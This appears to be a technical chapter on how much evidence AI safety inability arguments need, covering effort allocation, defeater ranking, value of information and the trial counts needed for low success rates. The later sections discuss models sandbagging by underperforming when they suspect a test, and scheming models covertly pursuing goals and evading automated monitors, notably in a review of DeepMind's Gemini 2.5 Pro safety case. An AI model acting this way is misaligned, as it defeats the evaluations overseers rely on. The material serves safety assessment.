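Work on a doubtful subclaim adds more confidence than the same work on a strong one, but the returns usually shrink as the work goes on. Under a simple model of those returns, the plan that takes the least effort in the running example still requires about six times what the developer has already spent. Elicitation (C) gets the largest share of that effort, but every other subclaim needs more work too. The extra evidence is worth gathering only if it could change the release decision.

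### The square-root rule

Suppose x units of effort leave a doubt of a/x about a subclaim, so that doubling the effort halves the doubt. Failure-free testing follows this curve. According to *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, if a program passes N tests without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about ln(20)/N, or roughly 3/N. Nobody has shown that expert reviews or elicitation follow the same curve, so a/x is only a working assumption for most of the subclaims.

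Count the work done so far on each subclaim as one unit. Each a is then the starting doubt, for example 0.12 for C. The developer wants the smallest total effort for which the five doubts add up to the budget of 0.05. Lagrange multipliers are a standard method for minimising one quantity while holding another fixed. They combine the two in one expression, using an extra unknown μ:

L = (x₁ + … + xₙ) + μ × (a₁/x₁ + … + aₙ/xₙ − 0.05)

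At the minimum, a tiny change in any one effort leaves L unchanged, so every derivative is zero:

1 − μaᵢ/xᵢ² = 0, so xᵢ = √(μaᵢ) and the remaining doubt is aᵢ/xᵢ = √(aᵢ/μ)

Because μ is the same for every subclaim, the best remaining doubts are proportional to the square roots of the starting ones. Choosing μ so that they add up to the budget gives

total effort = (√a₁ + … + √aₙ)² / 0.05

The five square roots add up to 1.240, whose square is 1.537, so the plan takes 30.7 units.

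| Subclaim | Starting doubt | Total effort | Remaining doubt | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (scenarios) | 0.100 | 7.8 | 0.0128 | 98.7% |
| B (proxy tasks) | 0.080 | 7.0 | 0.0114 | 98.9% |
| C (elicitation) | 0.120 | 8.6 | 0.0140 | 98.6% |
| D (scores) | 0.005 | 1.8 | 0.0029 | 99.7% |
| E (later changes) | 0.050 | 5.5 | 0.0090 | 99.1% |

At these levels, a little more effort on any subclaim would reduce doubt at the same rate, about 0.0016 per unit of effort. If one subclaim offered a better rate, the developer could save effort by moving work to it.

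An algebraic identity confirms that no other split is cheaper. Benkamra, Terbeche and Tlemcani (2012), in *An allocation scheme for estimating the reliability of a parallel-series system*, use it to decide how many tests each component should get. For two subclaims it is

total effort × total doubt = (√a₁ + √a₂)² + (x₂√a₁ − x₁√a₂)² / (x₁x₂)

The last term can't be negative, and it is zero only when the efforts are proportional to the square roots.

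An equal split of the doubt budget takes 10, 8, 12, 0.5 and 5 units for A to E, or 35.5 in total. A split in proportion to the starting doubts takes 7.1 units for each subclaim, which gives the same total, because both totals equal the number of subclaims times the sum of the starting doubts, divided by the budget. The equal split's real total is 36, because the developer has already spent one unit on D and can't take half of it back. The square-root rule saves about 13%, which is useful but small compared with the effort that any plan for reaching 0.95 requires.

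The rule differs from Albert's method, which brings all the improved subclaims to the same level because Albert assumed that every component has the same effort function. Under the effort function a/x, halving a doubt of 0.05 takes another 2.4 units of effort for C but only 1.6 for B, because C took more work to reach 0.05. The plan that takes the least total effort therefore leaves more doubt about C than about B.

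### Choosing the next unit of work

Survey statisticians call the same rule Neyman allocation. To get the most precise overall average, a pollster gives each group a number of interviews proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its answers. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives the gain from one more observation in a group that already has n. The equivalent here is that going from n units of effort to n + 1 reduces doubt by a/[n(n + 1)].

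The developer can use this formula to decide where each extra unit should go. A second unit on C removes 0.06 of doubt, compared with 0.05 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.025 for E. A third unit on C would remove only 0.02, so the first four extra units go to C, A, B and E, in that order. A second unit on D removes only 0.0025, so the developer should put a total of 19 extra units into the other subclaims before D becomes an equally good choice.

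These gains depend on the starting doubts, which are guesses. *TS-Neyman* warns that always picking the largest estimated gain can waste effort on groups whose early data happened to look unusually variable. *Position* (2025) suggests that AI evaluators with a limited number of queries first ask every question a few times, then divide the remaining queries among the questions according to the variation they observed. But *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that noise in a small first round can make this procedure less efficient than an equal split.

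A wrong guess about a starting doubt can raise the total doubt by more than the square-root rule lowers it. Suppose the starting doubt about D is really 0.05 instead of 0.005, because the score threshold rests on noisy human baselines. The square-root plan then leaves a total doubt of 0.076, while spreading the same 30.7 units of effort evenly over the five subclaims leaves 0.065. A developer who isn't sure of the starting doubts should shift some effort from the square-root plan towards an even spread.

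### Different prices and doubts that don't shrink

So far a unit of work has cost the same for every subclaim. If it instead costs pᵢ for subclaim i, the cheapest plan leaves doubts proportional to √(pᵢaᵢ), and its cost is the square of the sum of these roots, divided by the doubt budget. Suppose work on the threat scenarios (A) costs four times as much as the other work because it requires scarce experts on real attackers. The cheapest plan then costs 48.4, while keeping the old shares would cost 54.3. In the cheapest plan, the doubt about A rises from 0.0128 to 0.0203, and more work on the other four subclaims offsets the increase.

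A single test can also bear on several subclaims. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) compares testing a whole two-part series system with testing its parts. Testing only the whole system is best when all three tests cost the same, and testing only the parts is best when the whole-system test costs at least as much as the two part tests combined. A realistic exercise in which people attempt a complete attack with the model's help would test B and C together. By the same reasoning, it would be a poor choice for the developer if separate studies of B and C cost less in total.

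Some doubt may remain however much the developer works to reduce it. If no study can settle how well the proxy tasks represent attacks by secretive groups, part of the doubt about B is fixed. That part is subtracted from the doubt budget first, and the other doubts have to share what is left. The table shows the total effort for different fixed amounts within B's starting doubt of 0.08.

| Part of B's doubt that effort can't remove | Budget left | Total effort |
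|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 30.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 37.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 48.2 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 69.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 133.9 |
| 0.05 or more | none | impossible |

If the whole 0.08 were fixed, the argument could never reach its target. A fixed doubt about D would hardly matter, because leaving D at 0.005 raises total effort only from 30.7 to 31.4 units. The developer should therefore find out early how much of each large doubt further work could remove. If the fixed part is close to the budget, narrowing the release or adding safeguards will probably take less effort than more testing.

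### Ranking defeaters

Barrett and colleagues approach the same problem through defeaters. Investigating a defeater either refutes it, which raises confidence, or confirms it, which forces the developer to change the system or the argument. In Assurance 2.0, the developer must resolve every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt, so the order of investigation mainly affects how soon the developer learns which defeaters hold and how much work is wasted.

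Their procedure starts with defeaters that threaten the argument's logic, such as a challenge to a reasoning step. Next come those that would require the widest changes if confirmed, because such changes can invalidate finished work. The developer ranks the rest by a score, highest first:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the investigation confirms the defeater. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the investigation refuted the defeater. Effort is a relative rating from 0 to 1. A team can use the three weights to change how much each factor counts.

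The example uses two defeaters to the seven-day fragment, with invented values and all weights set to 1. The detection defeater is that novel attacks made without AI have gone unnoticed for many weeks. The shutdown defeater is that people have ignored the shutdown protocol under pressure to keep the system online.

| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
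| Shutdown | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The developer would therefore investigate detection first. The impacts were calculated by subtracting rounded numbers. Refuting the detection defeater raises one confidence from 0.6 to 0.85 and the fragment's confidence from 0.174 to 0.247, a gain of 0.073. Refuting the shutdown defeater raises another confidence from 0.8 to 0.9 and the fragment's confidence from 0.174 to 0.196, a gain of 0.022. Rounding inflated the smaller gain by more than a third, but correcting for it barely changes the scores, which become 1.37 and 0.84.

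The scores barely change because the formula adds impact to probability, and the impacts are at most about a tenth the size of the probabilities. Leaving impact out gives scores of 1.25 and 0.81. A third defeater with a probability of 0.85, an effort of 0.6 and an impact of only 0.001 would score 1.42 and rank first, although refuting it would add almost nothing to confidence.

Barrett and colleagues notice the difference in scale and advise teams to test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. With a weight of 10 on impact, the detection defeater would score 2.46 and rank above the third, at 1.43. But no fixed weight suits every safety case. Each impact is a product that includes the confidences in the rest of the argument, so impacts shrink as the argument grows, and the weight would have to grow to compensate. The weight on effort doesn't affect the ranking, because it divides every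 score by the same number. A team short of staff therefore can't use it to favour investigations that need less effort, which is the use Barrett and colleagues intended.

The sum also mixes two aims. A developer looking for a fatal flaw should care about the chance of confirming a defeater, while one trying to raise confidence should care about the chance of refuting it. A better score for raising confidence is (1 − probability) × impact / effort, which gives 0.030 for detection, 0.010 for shutdown and 0.0003 for the third defeater. Multiplying also solves the problem of scale, because shrinking every impact by the same factor doesn't change the ranking.

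### Evidence that could change the decision

A higher score or less doubt has no practical value by itself. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected benefit of deciding after seeing the evidence instead of before. Evidence is worth nothing if every possible result would lead to the same decision, even if we learn a lot from it.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains the standard measures using a model of traffic pollution and strokes. The expected value of perfect information is the gain from learning every unknown exactly. The expected value of partial perfect information is the gain from learning only some of them exactly, and no study of those unknowns can be worth more than this. The expected value of sample information is the gain from one particular study, and the study is worth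 doing if this exceeds its cost.

In the running example, suppose that releasing the model gains 1 unit if the argument is right and loses 19 if it is wrong, while withholding it gains nothing. Releasing then breaks even at a confidence of 0.95. Confidence is now 0.689, so the developer withholds the model. The table shows the value of learning for certain whether some of the subclaims are true.

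| Subclaims settled | Chance that all of them are true | Confidence in the argument if they are | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.880 | 0.783 | 0 |
| C, A | 0.792 | 0.870 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.729 | 0.945 | 0 |
| C, A, B, E | 0.692 | 0.995 | 0.62 |
| All five | 0.689 | 1 | 0.69 |

Knowing for certain whether C, A and B are true would be worth nothing, because the developer would still withhold the model if all three were. Knowing E as well makes the information worth 0.62. A developer who judges studies one at a time could therefore reject each of them, even though they would be worth doing together.

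At the break-even confidence of 0.95, releasing and withholding are equally good under these payoffs, so a programme that stops there gains nothing from a release. Aiming for 0.98 could be worth up to 0.42 units of benefit, but under the square-root rule it takes 76.9 units of effort instead of 30.7. A decision-maker who sets the target at the break-even point should expect a developer who pays for the evidence to aim higher.

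If confidence is already above the target, only evidence that lowers it below the target can change the decision. Suppose confidence is 0.96, so that releasing has an expected benefit of 0.96 − 0.04 × 19, or 0.2. A study that will leave confidence between 0.955 and 0.97 is worth nothing, but a study with a 2% chance of lowering it to 0.5 is worth 0.18, because it would prevent a release with an expected loss of 9. A developer in this position should look for the tests most likely to expose flaws in the argument.

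Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, reach a similar result for companies that evaluate AI agents after release. In their model, evaluation has no value if the company can't repair what it finds or has set its repair schedule in advance. If the company can make only one repair and has two candidate faults, the value of learning which is worse is the difference between their shortfalls. An AI developer who will release on a fixed date whatever the tests show is in the same position as a company with a preset repair schedule.

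Their model also covers evidence that goes out of date, which is the difficulty with E. The best interval between evaluations is roughly √(2c/(κq)), where c is the cost of an evaluation, κ is the penalty for uncertainty and q is how fast the agent drifts. If an evaluation costs four times as much, the company should wait twice as long. Zhang and Esposito studied 2,611 scored interviews conducted by an AI interviewer and estimated that after about five weeks, the uncertainty was as large as the biggest change they had seen between releases. They call this estimate imprecise, and it would be even harder to estimate how quickly new tools might restore a dangerous capability.

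How long a study takes also affects its value. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, written for chemical toxicity testing, weighs a test's duration alongside its cost and the uncertainty it removes. A slow study of real attackers may be worth less than a quicker, rougher one if the benefits of release are large.

### Why a plan can't promise to reach its target

The square-root plan sets how much doubt may remain about each subclaim. It can't guarantee that the evidence will be favourable, because expected confidence after a test equals confidence before it.

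Suppose a second team repeats the elicitation. If the first team's work was adequate (C), the second team finds nothing new. If it was inadequate, the second team discovers the missed capability three times in four. Out of 1,000 equally likely situations, C is true in 880 and false in 120. The second team finds something in 90 of those 120 and misses it in 30. A clean result therefore occurs in 910 situations, and C is true in 880 of them, so confidence in C rises to 0.967. In the other 90, confidence drops to 0. The average is

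0.91 × 0.967 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.88

which is the starting confidence. The same holds for any test, because

P(C) = P(clean) × P(C given clean) + P(not clean) × P(C given not clean)

is a rule of probability. With more than two results, the sum has more terms.

A clean result would raise confidence in the whole argument from 0.689 to 0.757. For this one test to bring C to the 98.6% that the plan requires, the second team would have to detect about nine in ten cases of inadequate elicitation. The a/x curve describes how doubt falls while the results stay favourable, and they may not. The chance of reaching the planned level is at most 0.88/0.986, or 89%, for C alone, and at most the 73% calculated earlier for the whole argument.

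By the same rule, the confidences in the defeater example are too high. The 0.6 confidence in detecting attacks within one day ignored the defeater, and refuting the defeater would raise it to 0.85. But the defeater has a 75% chance of being right, in which case attacks go unnoticed for weeks and confidence in one-day detection should be close to zero. An assessor who believed these numbers should start at about 0.25 × 0.85, or 0.21. The same correction reduces the confidence in a timely shutdown from 0.8 to about 0.32, and the confidence in the whole fragment from 0.174 to about 0.02. The values were only illustrative, but a real team that ranked its defeaters this way would have to account for them in its starting confidences.

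### Which subclaim to test first

An unfavourable result can still save money, because a developer who learns that C is false can skip the remaining tests, at least until the argument or the model changes. The order of testing therefore affects the expected cost.

Take two tests that are next to each other in the order. Test 1 costs c₁ and fails with probability q₁, and test 2 costs c₂ and fails with probability q₂. The developer runs the later test only if the earlier one passes, so the expected costs are

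test 1 first: c₁ + (1 − q₁) × c₂
test 2 first: c₂ + (1 − q₂) × c₁

Cancelling the terms common to both shows that test 1 should come first if q₂c₁ < q₁c₂, or equivalently c₁/q₁ < c₂/q₂. Swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order never raises the expected cost, so the best sequence runs in increasing order of cost divided by failure probability. Ünlüyurt (2025) gives this as the optimal order for any system that needs all its parts, in *Sequential testing problem*. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), three researchers found it independently in the 1960s.

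If every test takes the same effort, the developer should start with the subclaim most likely to fail. Suppose each test takes 1 unit of effort and settles its subclaim, so that the starting doubts are the failure probabilities. The order C, A, B, E, D then takes 4.09 units on average, and the reverse order takes 4.59. If the tests take different amounts of effort, C should come before A as long as C's test takes less than 1.2 times as much effort as A's, and before D as long as it takes less than 24 times as much as D's. If rechecking the scores (D) takes a day and repeating the elicitation (C) takes a month, D should go first, even though it will almost certainly pass.

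The defeater score without impact gives the same ranking, because it is then probability divided by effort, with the highest first. This simpler score is better for a team that wants to find a fatal flaw with little effort.

The derivation assumes that the result of one test doesn't change the probabilities for another. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) shows that the rule also works for tracing a breakdown when exactly one part is faulty. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order under other kinds of dependence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every long list of tests. Five tests have only 120 possible orders, so a developer who can estimate the dependence can compare them all.

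The best testing order also depends on repairs. If A fails, the developer may be able to add the missing scenarios, but these need new proxy tasks and new elicitation. At equal costs, testing C before A saves only 0.02 units on average. The chance that C passes and A then fails is 0.88 × 0.10, so having to repeat the elicitation in that case adds 0.088 units to the expected cost. If a repair would require new elicitation, the developer should therefore check the threat scenarios (A) first, even though C is the most doubtful subclaim.

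## Can the available evidence give each subclaim the confidence it needs?

Evaluators can reach the required confidence in D with a few thousand test runs. B and C are harder, because repeating a test doesn't show whether it was the right test or whether the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. Little evidence has been published on those points, so an assessor has to rely largely on judgement, which can be biased towards the confidence level the argument requires.

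### How many trials a low success rate requires

Many inability arguments rest on repeated failure. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, for example, would accept that a model can't manipulate a company's employees if it consistently fails manipulation tests after a red team has tried to bring the ability out. How many failures are enough depends on the claim. Suppose a developer wants 99% confidence that a model's success rate on a set of tasks is below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of n failures in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance has to be at most 0.01, so

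n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) = 4,602.9

and the developer needs 4,603 trials without a success. If the model succeeds once, the number rises to about 6,600.

The 99% describes the procedure, and turning it into a degree of belief requires a starting view. An assessor who starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would be 99% sure after 4,602 failures, so the two kinds of confidence are nearly the same here.

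The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If evaluators run each task m times and results within a task have a correlation of ρ, the correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 4,603 runs then provide as much evidence as about 2,400 independent runs, and the developer would need about 8,700 runs to compensate. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but correlation always makes a clean result less informative.

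Published results often leave out what a reader needs for this correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, and a user's chance of receiving a harmful response depends on the share of responses that are harmful. As Kaur points out, readers can't calculate that share from the published figures.

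Even 4,603 independent failures support only D, the subclaim about measured scores.

### What the other subclaims need

For the other subclaims, an assessor can ask how much likelier the evidence would be if the subclaim were true than if it were false. This number is the likelihood ratio. It is easiest to use with odds, which are confidence divided by doubt:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

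A confidence of 70% means odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and 99% means odds of 99. Going from 70% to 99% therefore takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99/2.33, or about 42.

The next table gives the ratio each subclaim needs to bring its doubt down to the level the square-root plan allows. The last column is for a more sceptical reviewer who starts with 70% confidence in every subclaim.

| Subclaim | Starting doubt | Doubt allowed | Ratio needed | Ratio needed from 70% |
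|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (scenarios) | 0.100 | 0.0128 | 8.6 | 33 |
| B (proxy tasks) | 0.080 | 0.0114 | 7.5 | 37 |
| C (elicitation) | 0.120 | 0.0140 | 9.6 | 30 |
| D (scores) | 0.005 | 0.0029 | 1.7 | 147 |
| E (later changes) | 0.050 | 0.0090 | 5.8 | 47 |

A ratio of 9.6 for C means that a reassuring result must be 9.6 times as likely after adequate elicitation as after inadequate elicitation. Even if adequate elicitation always produced a reassuring result, inadequate elicitation could produce one only about 10% of the time. For the sceptical reviewer, the limit is about 3%.

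The likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if each piece adds new information. Suppose a second team finds nothing, which raises confidence in C to 0.967, as calculated earlier. A third team that uses the same methods will miss whatever the second team missed, so if it also finds nothing, confidence stays at 0.967. If the third team instead uses independent methods that catch three in four of the cases the second team would miss, finding nothing raises confidence to 0.992.

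### The ceiling on a clean test

Kaur uses likelihood ratios to work out an "evidential ceiling", the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. The calculation compares two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful output. Either the rate is an elevated p, or it is an acceptable fraction r of p. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, because safety reports commonly claim to have halved a rate. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the ratio in favour of the acceptable rate is

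[(1 − rp) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result on all of them has a likelihood ratio of 13.7, which raises an assessor's confidence from 70% to 97%. If it is 0.1%, the ratio is 1.3 and confidence rises only to 75%, because harms that rare would probably not appear in 520 prompts under either hypothesis.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of prompts required. The figures for ratios of 2, 10 and 100 are Kaur's, and the same formula gives the column for a ratio of 42.

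| Elevated rate | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 42 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 742 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 7,470 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 74,748 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 747,529 | 921,028 |

A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs the last column. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for a ratio of 100 at a rate of 1% but not for a ratio of 10 at 0.1%. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit. At that limit, a clean result cannot reach a ratio of 2 if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, or a ratio of 42 if it is below about 0.0075% (one in 13,000).

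These figures hold only if the prompts are independent and the scoring rule stays fixed. A stricter judge would count more outputs as harmful, which would raise p and make a clean result more informative. Kaur based the assumed harm rates on sparse published estimates and doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, lies below the boundary. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and goes back to a 1983 medical paper on trials in which nothing went wrong.

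Kaur also concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. Both results favour the acceptable rate, because it would produce about two or three harmful outputs and the elevated rate would produce about five.

The comparison doesn't apply to a claim that the model can't do something at all, for which Kaur uses a different ratio. If a test procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success has a ratio of 1/ε against the claim. With ε at 1%, one such success would lower an assessor's confidence in inability from 95% to 16%.

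### Why more trials can't make up for weak elicitation

The ceiling is much higher for a skilled attempt to bring out a capability than for a fixed list of prompts. Kaur describes such an attempt by how often it succeeds against a dangerous model (q₁) and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one (q₀). A failed attempt then gives a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁) in favour of the acceptable model. In Kaur's illustration, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so its failure gives a ratio of 9. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 1.5, so a high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough.

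A whole campaign counts as one trial, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each after seeing the previous answer, has completed one trial. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

For an inability claim, q₀ is close to zero, because a model without the capability can't show it. The ratio is then 1/(1 − q₁), or 1 divided by the chance that the evaluators miss a capability that exists. Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that a model can't do the proxy tasks, and thinks a capable model would fail them one time in five because the elicitation was too weak. Suppose also that, when the elicitation works, a capable model succeeds in one trial in ten. A capable model then fails n trials in a row with probability

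0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ

while an incapable model always fails. Ten failures give a ratio of 2.1 and a confidence of 83%. Fifty give 4.9 and 92%. After 4,603 failures, the ratio is 5 and the confidence is still 92%. More trials shrink the second term, but the 0.2 stays, so the ratio can never exceed 5. To reach 99%, the assessor would have to believe that weak elicitation hides a capability at most one time in 42.

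Independent elicitation efforts could raise confidence above this limit. If a second team had its own one-in-five chance of missing the capability, the combined ratio would be 25 and the confidence 98.3%. But if the model recognised tests and underperformed in all of them, the teams' results would not be independent, because they would all depend on one decision by the model. Kaur shows that all the tests together can't reveal more than that decision does.

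Evaluators can measure their miss rate with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. If their procedure detects the capability in that model, they have some evidence that it would do so in others. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the capability in them.

Even perfect results on a few reference models would leave considerable doubt. If evaluators found the capability in all five of their reference models, an assessor who began by treating every miss rate as equally likely would put the chance of a miss on the next model at 1/7. That limits the ratio to 7 and the confidence to 94%. Lowering the chance of a miss to 1/42 would take 41 reference models without a miss. Kaur adds that evaluators learn little from a reference model if the real model behaves differently when it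 suspects a test.

### How well the proxy tasks predict the real ones

Kaur shows why test scores alone can't support B, the subclaim about proxy tasks. A harm that is almost absent from the test prompts may be common in actual use, so a test that finds no harm places no limit on harm after release unless something links the test prompts to actual use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary use, while test prompts are meant to imitate attackers, and Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

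*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes testing directly whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. Researchers would first score the tasks on several dimensions to see how similar they are. The paper's example of a passing result is an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks.

That would be far too weak for B. Suppose proxy and real performance both follow bell curves across models, with an R² of 0.25, and the danger threshold is at the middle of each curve. A third of the models that score below the threshold on the proxy would be above it on the real task. Reducing that share to the 1.1% allowed for B would take an R² of about 0.999. If dangerous models are rare, far fewer of the low scorers would be dangerous, so a weaker proxy could be enough, but an assessor who relies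 on this would need separate evidence that dangerous models are rare.

Experiments with people can test B and C together by measuring what users achieve with the model's help. The same paper recommends that such studies have at least 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. At the usual significance level of 0.05, a null result from such a study has a ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, which raises an assessor's confidence from 70% to 97.8%. With 80% power, the ratio is only 4.75 and confidence rises to 91.7%. One well-designed study could therefore support the argument more strongly than thousands of extra test runs, provided the participants and tasks resemble the real ones.

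### An outside review of DeepMind's inability case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies this kind of standard to a real argument. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm within the company by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers don't intend. To do so, a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own circumstances, called situational awareness. DeepMind tested for both abilities on proxy tasks and concluded that the model lacked what it would need.

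Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They first read it separately and wrote down their doubts. Two of them then each checked the logic of one branch and criticised the other's work. The team also traced possible routes to harm, searched for counter-examples and weighed the evidence.

To weigh the evidence, they asked whether each test result would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false, the comparison behind a likelihood ratio. Their main findings used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of numbers, because the likelihoods were too subjective and the results overlapped. The two reviewers who did this work thought the exercise sharpened their thinking but its outputs were "not directly useful".

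DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness overlapped heavily. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each distinct test had a likelihood ratio of 2, an invented figure, the combined ratio would be 2,048 for eleven tests and 8 for three. An assessor who started at 70% confidence would reach 99.98% with eleven distinct tests and 95% with three.

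Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim real support. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get past an automated monitor. A model could fail the third test because it planned poorly, even if it was good at stealth. The reviewers judged the other two to be weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

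The reviewers graded the evidence on situational awareness the same way as the evidence on stealth. They found moderate support for the claim that the model doesn't reliably show the behaviour these tests measure, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the ability in deployment. In the running example, this again counts as doubt about B.

They also challenged DeepMind's list of dangerous situations, the equivalent of A. DeepMind had assumed that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers cited two failures that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition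 of severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. But the CrowdStrike outage is enough to show that severe harm can happen in ways that stealth tests don't cover.

The reviewers turned their main objections into three counter-cases, structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. In the first, they pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, so low test scores showed only the minimum the model could do. They added that systems capable of severe harm typically must be shown to have failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹, which no one has done by testing behaviour alone. By the calculation above, showing this with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion trials without a failure.

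The second counter-case is that human oversight may be weaker for AI than for employees, since models work faster and can produce more than people can check. The third is that tests of the product aren't enough without assurance about the company and its processes. For example, results for one version don't automatically apply to the next, which bears on E. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers noted that developers are improving many of the abilities that could undermine it.

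*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a later attempt to reuse DeepMind's argument in a safety case for a fictional robotics company. It summarises the review's finding as "only weak confirmation for the stronger claims" and includes a plan to remove the inability branch. Some of the same people worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent second opinion. The later paper also predicts that inability arguments will stop being viable for the most capable models. Its own safety case has a numerical target of 1 in 10,000, and its unresolved defeaters include the lack of a derivation or confidence assessment for this figure.

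### Language models as a panel of experts

If evidence can't settle a subclaim, someone has to estimate its probability. Barrett and colleagues report a study in which researchers interviewed 19 safety practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Several doubted that anyone could reliably reduce the evidence for a claim to a single number.

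Barrett and colleagues tried to make such estimates more reproducible by adapting the Delphi method of repeated expert estimates. Their experts were 50 instances of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini, with 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. In each round, every instance gave a probability and then received a summary of all the answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward the experts whose answers changed least between rounds.

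Barrett and colleagues validated the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which appeared after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters and was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. They note that the comparison gave the humans an advantage, because the humans could use information that came out months after the model's data ended. The panel also tended to disagree more on the questions it got wrong, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

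Good calibration on these questions doesn't show that the panel can support a confidence of 99%. A forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated if 40% of the events happen, but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. An inability argument also requires accurate forecasts at probabilities near 0% or 100%, which the panel tended to avoid. Even if the panel had given all 100 predictions a probability of 99% and all had been correct, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 3%. A bound below 1% would require 299 such forecasts without an error. The questions would also have to resemble claims about AI capabilities, and few such claims have a known answer.

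Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues was to hold.

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% |
| Serious attacks stay secret | 69% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Combined scores hide real capabilities | 68% |
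| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Attackers have better data than the evaluators | 73% |
| Models scheme to resist fine-tuning | 19% |

If each of these defeaters would break the argument on its own, confidence in the argument can be at most 27%, because the most likely defeater has a 73% chance of being true. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of the defeaters with further work, so the estimates apply to an unfinished safety case.

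Over ten repetitions of the whole process, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this as an advantage over human panels, whose members can differ widely. But instances of one model share training data and may share its mistakes, so their agreement shows only that the procedure is repeatable. Seven of the eight estimates lie between 62% and 73%, which could mean that the panel hardly distinguished between the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues suggest mixing human experts with the models. A newer model might do better, but someone would have to validate it again with questions from after its training.

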